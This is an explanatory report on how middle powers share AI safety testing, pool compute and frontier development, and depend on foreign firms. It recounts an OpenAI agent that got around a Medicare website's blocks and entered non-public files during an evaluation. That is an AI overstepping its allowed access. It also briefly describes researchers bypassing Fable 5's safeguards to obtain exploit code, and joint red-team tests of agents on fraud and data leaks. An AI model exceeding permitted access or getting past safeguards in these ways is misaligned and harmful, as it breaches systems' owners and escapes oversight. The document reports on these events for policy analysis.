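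A third model also graded the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of those in Telugu, an Indian language. One prompt asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named man's hair. The grading model accepted the reply because it included a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the rest was practical help.

Local reviewers sometimes found flaws in the test questions. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not work as a test under Canadian law, because the copyright expired there in 2016. A central team in Singapore or London might well have missed that.

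Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, running Mistral Large on 40 hacking exercises and a large set of prompts that France had developed. Japan and South Korea translated material so that members could check whether language affected the model's performance.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for a larger, closed model and 23% for a smaller, open-weight one. These rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent could also fail if it was unable to complete a harmless task.

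The two models used as automatic graders did worse than in the previous exercise. They disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and they were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Canada's team also helped explain why one model, judged by pass rates alone, seemed to protect sensitive information 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The reviewers found that the model often failed to operate the translated tools, so it could not finish the harmful actions it had started. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

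Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, which covered 119 hacking exercises. The analysts found several faults in the tests, including a set of instructions that gave the wrong file name and caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The published findings also contradict each other on which of two models is sensitive to a setting that controls randomness, with one model given in the detailed analysis and the other in the closing summary. The error is small, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test.

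### Did the members' skill grow?

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record each member's role, and the table simplifies their results. "Contributed" means that the member did work such as translating prompts, reviewing answers or writing new tasks, but there is no record that it ran a model. The report on the first exercise names only the three leaders.

| Member | Late 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
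|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not named | Led and ran models | Contributed |
| Australia | Not named | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | Not named | Contributed | Ran models |
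| South Korea | Not named | Contributed | Ran models |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada | Not named | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not named | Contributed | Contributed |

The best evidence that expertise spread is the rise in the number of members that ran models, from three to four and then to six. The evidence is stronger because France and South Korea did more than repeat Singapore's tests. France tried a different model and wrote new instructions for the automatic grader, and South Korea investigated whether larger models behaved more safely.

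However, the table partly reflects how the members divided the work. Japan ran models in the second exercise but not in the third, five months later, though its institute presumably still knew how. Some of the skill also existed before the network did. Australia's researchers came partly from Data61, the digital research arm of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia did not announce an AI safety institute until November 2025, after all three exercises.

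Kenya's progress is harder to judge. Its institute only reviewed and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, but in the third it also wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran these tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya wanted to run them itself. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs either, so national income does not fully explain the division of labour.

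Kenya would show more convincing growth if it ran its fraud tasks on a newer model without Singapore's help. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to do this. They also found no joint exercise published after July 2025, a long gap in a field where testers' experience quickly goes out of date.

### Sharing the work and checking it

Joint testing saved the members some work. In the second exercise, each member reviewed one to three languages and received results for up to ten. Even a large institute would have struggled to find enough reviewers for Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi on its own. The members also agreed to use Britain's testing software, Inspect, for the cybersecurity strand, so they spent much less time reconciling results than in the first exercise.

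But the three institutes found the errors in that first exercise because they all ran the same test. If Singapore had run the mathematics problems for everyone, all the members would have received its score of 89.9%, and probably none would have had a reason to question it.

A small state that relies on someone else's report loses an independent chance to catch faults. Suppose each institute has a 10% chance of missing a serious fault in a model. If three institutes test independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand, but if two of them only read the third's report, all three will miss it one time in ten. The real benefit of repeating a test is smaller, because institutes that use the same questions and software are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

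A sensible compromise is for each member to repeat a sample of the tests, as Japan and Australia did in the second exercise by each rerunning the tests in one language. This costs much less than a full repeat and keeps national staff in practice, which helped preserve skills in earlier pools such as the European medicines network. Adan and colleagues would go further, giving every participant direct access to the models and having each lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring.

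Joint testing seems so far to have added a little to national expertise and replaced almost none of it, mainly because members have kept their own institutes. Relying on one or two strong institutes is a more serious concern for unreleased frontier models, which most members cannot test at all.

### Who can test a model before its release?

The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest of the government testing bodies. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million. It has tested models from leading American companies before release, but no British law requires those companies to cooperate.

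CAISI is much smaller, with about $10 million a year from Congress, though it can draw on experts elsewhere in the American government. It also relies on voluntary agreements. The first two, which its predecessor signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after release.

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025 and started with about €46.5 million from existing budgets, but testing models is only part of its job. Its advantage is legal, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that refuse. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing. However, the act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so it is much less clear that officials could demand access to a model that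 a company was still using only in its own laboratory.

The EU therefore has more power than Britain to require tests but fewer people who can carry them out. Together they could make a strong evaluator, though each would still need to keep companies' secrets, and a British institute could use the EU's powers only if the Commission appointed its staff as experts.

Governments can also restrict each other's access to AI models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026). Anthropic took the models offline to comply, though it said it did not think the restrictions were warranted. Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that Emmanuel Macron was glad American officials had recognised the danger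 but called their reaction "strictly nationalist".

Unless Washington made exceptions, an order based on nationality would have excluded the staff of most institutes in the network, however skilled they were. American officials could in principle have kept their access while their closest allies lost theirs. A few days later, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Washington would still decide which countries benefited from such a scheme.

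Proposed American laws could widen the gap between federal evaluators and everyone else. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, though none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

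Other countries could benefit from these laws without doing anything. A model that American regulators blocked would probably not reach users abroad either, and American evaluators would have more findings, which they could share if their government let them. But foreign governments would have no say in what counted as dangerous and no right to see the results. A company that had already passed a compulsory American test might also be less willing to volunteer for a British one.

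### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Even a country with capable testers may depend on a company to tell it what a model has done. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking up public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation and got around the site's blocks. OpenAI noticed the breach in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

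OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". The department responsible then took another five days to inform Australia's cybersecurity centre. Emails and texts later revealed other delays within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

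The breach did little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the government could not have known that in June, because its own systems had not detected it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

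Australia had run models in two of the network's three exercises, including the cybersecurity tests of July 2025. That experience could help it investigate, and its AI Safety Institute joined the taskforce reviewing the response. But Australia could not have learned from that experience what was happening during an evaluation inside OpenAI. It would have needed better monitoring of its own websites, or a law requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly. Britain is considering such a law, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

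### Norway and Finland's proposal

Albanese was also among 22 political leaders who endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September 2026. The leaders ask companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also say countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation capabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

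Its most ambitious proposal is for UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers that model but has left the institution's form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers chose not to ask companies to slow down or pause.

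An inspectorate of this kind would go well beyond what the testing network does, because it would need a right of access to models and a way to enforce that right. The statement provides neither, and Chatham House calls it "just a call to action". At least five of the network's members support the statement: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The United States and China, where the most advanced developers are, have not signed it, and neither has Britain, which has the strongest testing institute of any government.

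The initiative has continued since its launch. At a video meeting of ministers on 28 October, Romania offered to share its experience of security threats, particularly in thematic groups, according to Prompt Media's *Dan Neculăescu, la reuniunea la nivel înalt* (2026).

Norway does not belong to the testing network, but on 12 November British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway, including on testing methods, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. This should help Norway sooner than a UN institution could, though one more country will be learning from the same institute how to test models.

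## Could a jointly built frontier model serve each member?

States that built a frontier model together could test it whenever they liked, since no outside developer could refuse them access. They could also choose its training data and decide who may use it. In November 2025, 29 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, argued for such a project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that middle powers could produce frontier models together, and that no other affordable option would give them competitive AI and protect their sovereignty.

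### Why states might share the cost of training

Developers pay once to train a model, but the cost of running it grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. If n states divide a training cost F equally, and running the model costs c per user each year, a state with u users pays F/n once and cu every year.

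If ten states split the cost of a $6.6 billion training run equally, each would pay $660 million. An eleventh member would lower that to $600 million and take nothing from the others, whereas a new member of a supercomputer pool would also want machine hours. But each state's annual bill for using the model stays the same however many states join. If 30 million people in one member state used it, at a hypothetical annual cost of $40 each for chips and electricity, that state would pay $1.2 billion a year.

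Each member would therefore need to own or rent chips to run the model. Abecassis and colleagues deal only with the machines for training and leave deployment to the members.

### The cost of reaching the frontier

Abecassis and colleagues base their projection of training costs on an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $480 million, including hardware and electricity but not salaries. The chips and other hardware in the leading cluster of 2025 cost about $3 billion. Abecassis and colleagues assume that these costs will keep growing at their past rates, by a factor of 2.4 a year for training runs and 1.9 a year for clusters.

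| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.48 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.15 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The arithmetic is right, since 0.48 × 2.4³ = 6.6 and 3 × 1.9³ = 20.6. The columns overlap because the cost of a run includes part of the cluster's cost. A group of rich countries could afford these sums. Ten states splitting the cost of the 2028 cluster would pay about $2.1 billion each, roughly three and a half times JUPITER's budget.

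However, the projections are probably too low. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own projection for that year. Leicht (2026) reports in *The Moonshot* that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice the table's figure for buying the leading cluster of 2026.

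Delay would also be expensive. If the price of a leading cluster keeps growing 1.9 times a year, it will rise nearly sevenfold in three years, and JUPITER took longer than that. A pool that budgeted for today's frontier would therefore open with a machine far behind the frontier at that time.

### How much compute the middle powers have

Abecassis and colleagues measure national compute in "H100 equivalents". The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and a newer chip that does twice as much computing counts as two. In October 2025, they counted 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, or about one for every 14 in the United States. JUPITER alone would account for some 30% of the six countries' total. Epoch AI, which compiled the data, estimated in 2025 that its list covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing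 capacity, so the ratio is a better guide than the totals.

Middle powers have planned much more since then. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, is spending €11–13 billion on a data-centre campus for up to 100,000 AI chips, according to Marchandon's *Cohere, Aleph Alpha combine to target enterprise AI market*. The site could hold more chips than all six countries had in the October 2025 count. Seven Gigafactories would add at least 700,000 chips. But at Schwarz's price per chip, the €30 billion that the EU hopes to raise for them would buy only about 250,000, so private investors would have to contribute far more than the planned minimum.

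American companies are also building quickly. Fortune reported in October 2026 (*Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with the 2025 figure of just over $300 billion that Abecassis and colleagues used for American companies. Some of this money pays for things a joint project would not need, such as Amazon's warehouses and data centres that serve other companies' websites. Still, the middle powers have not obviously caught up, since the EU's share of world computing capacity seems to have stayed at about 5%.

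### From one training run to a lasting programme

A training run produces one model, and Leicht expects a new frontier system to be useful for about three months before competitors overtake it. To keep up, a developer has to run many experiments, abandon the ones that fail and start on the next model, all while paying its staff. Abecassis and colleagues accept this and think no single middle power could sustain such a programme. They put the cost of its infrastructure at tens of billions of dollars.

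Leicht's estimate is about ten times higher, at $500 billion over four years. He itemises it as follows.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented compute until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
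| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Chips explain most of the difference between the two estimates. Leicht wants about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100. That is over five times the American total in the October 2025 count. He thinks the project needs so many because most of a laboratory's computing happens outside the main training run, in experiments, later stages of training, and AI agents that write and run much of the laboratory's code. For the same reason, he considers the low training costs reported for some Chinese models misleading.

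Leicht warns that his numbers could be far off, and a few need correcting. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of those salaries would come to $3–5 billion. A more important error comes from rising company valuations. He expected $25 billion to buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector. By autumn 2026, investors valued the Canadian developer Cohere at nearly C$36 billion (about US$26 billion) and Mistral at more than €21 billion, so buying those two companies alone would cost about $50 billion.

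Spread evenly, $500 billion is $125 billion a year, less than Meta's maximum capital spending for 2026. It is also around 0.5% of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely founding members. Governments have spent more than that in emergencies. But if Canada paid in proportion to its economy, it would contribute about $11 billion a year, while its plan for a national supercomputer provides up to C$890 million over seven years. The $500 billion estimate also includes little for serving the general public, because Leicht assumes the project would have few outside users at first.

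His plan would also use up capacity that members already have. The project would take over government supercomputers until the new data centres opened, so a climate scientist in Germany might lose her time on JUPITER. It would also absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, ignoring most of their existing structure. If the project collapsed in its third year, France might have lost Mistral without gaining a leading joint model.

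### Would the researchers come, and where would they live?

According to Abecassis and colleagues, Meta had plenty of chips and data but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They think the middle powers could do better by "calling home" their own researchers. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in a country other than the United States and China.

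This count is generous. It is drawn from the 100 most-cited people who list machine learning as a field on Google Scholar. A Canadian who moved to California 20 years ago is among the 87, and so is anyone from a country that would never join the partnership. Citations also favour people who wrote influential papers long ago, but a new laboratory mostly needs people who have trained large models recently. The count gives a rough idea of how many famous researchers might have a personal reason to listen to an offer, but it is weak evidence of how many would accept one.

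Leicht would recruit mainly from the frontier firms, because their employees know techniques that the firms have not published. He wants a founding group of about seven, 150 senior researchers, and another 3,000 or so technical staff. Learning the firms' techniques by hiring their employees could become harder as companies keep more secrets from their own staff and AI agents do more of the work. A new project would at first have to buy those agents from its competitors, and Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models.

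Even if the project recruits well, some members could end up with fewer skilled people at home. Abecassis and colleagues want a few core sites, fewer than there are member states, because they think good researchers need to work near one another. If the best Belgian engineers moved to a site in Paris, Belgium would lose them at least for a while. CERN partly avoided this problem because university teams could build detectors and analyse results at home, but the main training run is harder to divide that way.

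Pooled data would be easier for every member to keep. Abecassis and colleagues point out that most of the data behind frontier models is already public. The expensive part is material that experts write or label. States could share that cost and each keep a copy. If doctors in six countries checked a large set of medical questions, the set would still be useful to all six if the joint model failed.

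### One laboratory, national companies or a club

Abecassis and colleagues propose that member governments oversee the partnership while appointed leaders run it without seeking consensus on every decision. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff, and might receive rights to the model in proportion to their contributions. Members would delegate most decisions to the leaders, but would probably want to keep their vetoes on sensitive questions, such as whether armies may use the model.

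*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving more of the work to the members. National entities, such as Mistral in France or the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain, would form a "Public AI Company" and cooperate on pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Each country could then do its own post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks, languages or rules, and run the result in local data centres. The paper compares the national entities to flag-carrying airlines that own and operate the aircraft they buy from Airbus.

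This design could preserve considerable skill, because engineers in each country would keep working on a model that people there use. It might also settle disputes like the one over Dokdo, since South Korea could correct its own version without having to outvote the other members. But a country that did only post-training would get no practice building the underlying model, much as Britain, in Airbus, has skill in wings but not in whole airliners.

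Tan and colleagues would also start with far less money. They think ten people could build a first product in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time. That would test whether the national laboratories can work together, though not whether they can reach the frontier. They want to begin with a few laboratories, avoid permanent national quotas and plan in advance how to close the company if it fails.

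Tan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the Airbus comparison, including the faster pace of AI and the difference in customers. In the 1960s, makers of jet airliners sold to a few airlines, many of them close to governments, whereas AI developers sell to millions of people. A government can tell its ministries which model to use, but it can't easily do the same for the public. In mid-2025, Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France, its home country.

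*Capability club*, an article published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, is more modest still. It proposes that middle powers jointly research cheaper or different routes to advanced AI. The EU would also let other members use its Gigafactories in return for payment and assured access to their computers, so European researchers might use British or Canadian machines. The club would later offer some of the benefits to poorer countries, which now often have to choose between American and Chinese AI.

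Members of such a club would keep their own machines, so they would have a better fallback than members of a single joint laboratory. But research and reciprocal access would not by themselves produce a frontier model, so someone would still have to pay for the training. The article proposes leaving AI regulation until later because many middle powers currently care more about innovation. Postponing regulation makes the club easier to start but gives its members little joint authority.

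### What Canada and Germany have started

In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration on AI research and skills and launched their Sovereign Technology Alliance, as CityNews' *Canada and Germany sign declaration of intent to grow AI field together* (2026) reported. Seven months later they promised LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory, up to C$300 million. Canada will provide up to C$150 million and Germany up to €100 million, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026).

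In this case two governments are paying for AI development together, but the total is only a little over US$200 million, less than half the estimated price of training Grok 4. LawZero also has a different aim, which is to build "Scientist AI", a system that would give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a safeguard on other developers' models. Leicht thinks laboratories like this are worth funding but are long shots, because a company with far more compute would probably find any better method first.

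LawZero (2026) plans to put its computing infrastructure in Canada, with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, and open an office in Berlin. The office should bring Germany some researchers, but if Germany wants a fallback, it will also need a copy of whatever LawZero builds and chips to run it on.

The planned merger of Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha involves much more money. The companies announced it in April 2026 and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) later described the merger as in its final stages. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere's shareholders should receive about 90% of it and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to a Handelsblatt report relayed by Infinity Compliance.

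On 29 October, Canada said it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere as part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion. Head Topics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake* reports that the government has not said what percentage it will own. If it invests the full amount at the announced valuation of C$35.7 billion, its stake would be about 4.5%.

In BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026), Solomon gave three reasons for the purchase: keeping the company and its intellectual property in Canada, letting Canadians share in any profits, and getting "a seat at the table". He would not disclose the commercial terms, so outsiders can't tell how much influence Canada has bought. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that Cohere did promise to stay headquartered and incorporated in Canada, create at least 1,000 jobs and spend at least C$1.7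 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030.

Germany is connected mostly through a private company, Schwarz, which is leading the funding round. Canada is the only national government among the investors that Cohere (2026) named. The others include Nvidia and Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco.

The merger therefore combines two companies, and possibly some of their countries' talent, but not state authority. Canada and Germany have not agreed to decide jointly which models Cohere trains or whom it serves first in an emergency. Each government can influence the company through its laws and contracts, and Canada can also use its shares. Cohere (2026) promises "safeguards and oversight mechanisms" for both markets, but this promise does not give the two governments a vote on those decisions.

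The deal could still increase what each state can do. Cohere designs its models to run on customers' own computers, so a German ministry could keep using one, without further improvements, if the company stopped serving it. Aleph Alpha had given up developing large general-purpose models before the merger, according to Mukherjee and Pasquini, so Germany had little frontier development left to lose. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will remain a research centre, and one of its founders is due to become Cohere's chief research officer.

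Cohere's funding round, about US$5 billion if it raises the full amount, is less than the projected cost of a single leading training run in 2028. The company also has to spend some of that money on products and customers.

### Is a model just behind the frontier worth building?

Leicht argues that governments should not spend heavily on a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He considers two possible futures. If the United States restricts its best models and those models are decisive for security and the economy, a fast-follower's weaker models will not protect anyone. If American companies keep selling their best models to everyone, a state can buy them instead of funding a fast-follower.

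He is not really urging governments to spend $500 billion either, and he thinks that in practice none will. He expects some readers to take his plan as a proposal and others as proof that the idea is hopeless. For now he prefers deals that secure access to American models.

Unlike Leicht, Abecassis and colleagues think a partnership could be useful without leading the world. It could raise productivity, reduce dependence and strengthen its members' position in negotiations, and they think it would leave behind researchers, data and infrastructure even if it fell short. Yet they concede that only frontier-competitive capabilities would reduce the main dangers they describe, which are dependence on foreign AI and weakness without it. This brings them closer to Leicht's view on those two dangers.

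Many outcomes are possible between Leicht's two futures. The United States might restrict only its newest models, or only some uses, or cut off access for six months. A tax office could manage with a year-old model, but a cybersecurity agency might not if its attackers had the newest one. A state that mainly wants to protect ordinary public services therefore has more reason to accept a second-best model than one worried about war.

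A joint model's effect on a country's bargaining position depends on what other models the country could use. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 to a country and a joint model is worth 80. With no other alternative, the joint model reduces what the country would lose if America cut off access from 100 to 20. But if the country could already download an open-weight model worth 75, the joint model reduces the loss only from 25 to 20. Those 5 points might be valuable if the joint model were more trustworthy or better in the country's languages, but they would be hard to justify at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

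Leicht also expects the United States to try to break up a project that threatened its lead, for instance by offering one member data centres and exemptions from export controls. He would guard against this by making members commit most of their money, staff and machines with no way to withdraw them. This might well hold the pool together, but a member that left for a good reason, such as the pool using the model in a way that the member's voters rejected, would keep very little.

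### What would each member hold at the end?

Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license the model, run it centrally, release it openly or combine these options, though they assume licences for illustration. The choice greatly affects national capacity, even if every member has the same vote and the model works equally well for all of them.

| What the member holds | While the pool works | If the pool ends or shuts the member out |
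|---|---|---|
| A remote service | Its people send requests to the pool's data centres | Nothing it can run |
| A licence to run the model at home | It uses its own chips, within the terms of the licence | A working copy, but perhaps no right to use it |
| The weights, with a permanent right to use and change them | It can adapt the model without asking | A model that gradually becomes outdated |
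| The weights, training code and data, and people who helped to build the model | It can also find faults and retrain the model | A team that can maintain the model or join another project |

A model's weights, which are its trained parameters, are easy to copy, but running the model takes much more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. If each AI chip has about 200 gigabytes of memory, a state needs at least ten chips just to hold one copy, and it might need thousands to serve its whole population. A member that spent its entire AI budget on the shared training run could own the weights and still have to rent chips from a foreign company to use them.

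Staff who can retrain the model would help a member keep it useful for longer. They could update it for a new tax law or fix a security fault without waiting for the pool. They could not repeat a $6.6 billion training run on a national budget, so this fallback would keep existing services running but not keep the member at the frontier. A member would have such staff only if it had given them real work during the project, through national post-training teams or regular stays at the core sites.

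Giving every member a copy of the model may become harder as the model improves. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to block the release of open-weight models once they become dangerous enough, for example because they could help someone make a weapon. The same worry would apply inside the pool. If 15 members each had the weights, thieves would have 15 places to steal them from and would presumably choose the one with the worst security.

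Abecassis and colleagues think members' different interests would make it difficult for the pool to withhold the model from everyone. But members with core sites might still persuade the others to keep the weights at those sites. The other members would then depend on the pool's data centres much as they now depend on an American company's, though they would have a vote on how the pool runs them.

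## What can a pool do when a few outside firms hold the capabilities?

Pooling cannot create authority that no member has. If none of six governments can order a company to keep a service running, all six together can't either. Most governments are in this position with the companies that build frontier models. A company's home state, whose law governs it, has the most authority over it. For these companies, that is usually the United States or China today.

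### Who runs the data centres and makes the chips

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine where AI data centres are, which countries' companies run them, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. They surveyed nine large cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world's public cloud market. Some news reports misreported this as nine companies controlling 70% of AI data centres.

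The nine providers had 132 hubs with AI chips. The table combines GZERO Media's count by operator with the count by location in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

| | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs run by companies from | 87 | 39 | 6 | 0 |
| Hubs on the territory of | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |

The EU has more hubs on its territory than the United States, but European companies run only six. American companies run at least 61 outside the United States. The count does not measure size, so a huge site in Virginia and a small one in Milan would each count once. It also excludes public machines such as JUPITER and smaller European cloud companies outside the nine companies counted.

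Chip ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

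OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so a pool could in principle rent from the same owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. That leaves capacity for others, but American companies own most of it.

American companies also design most of the specialised chips used for AI, called accelerators. The Oxford researchers estimate that American suppliers provide 95.5% of them, according to Sherwood News. Manufacturing is concentrated elsewhere. The Taiwanese company TSMC had a 72.5% share of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), though that includes chips for phones and cars. TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company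 ASML.

A government that builds a data centre at home may still leave a foreign company in charge of it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to autumn 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share was 56% by value.

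The host state can regulate what happens on its territory, but the home state can also regulate what its companies do abroad. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to comply with official demands for data held in other countries. Richardson and colleagues call their estimates rough, partly because they could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

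On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that used it to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence. The order applied worldwide and covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg News report carried by News Times. The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited national security but gave no details of the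 concern.

The law firm Mayer Brown describes two of the legal grounds the letter gave in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One provision lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when exports might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

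The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software weaknesses for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine work. It found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

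The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But even if the government was right about the danger, its remedy treated a hospital in Lyon the same as a foreign spy agency.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The decision may have shortened the episode, because American customers also lost access and had reason to complain. If a firm could verify nationality, it could cut off only foreigners, and its home government would have less reason to relent.

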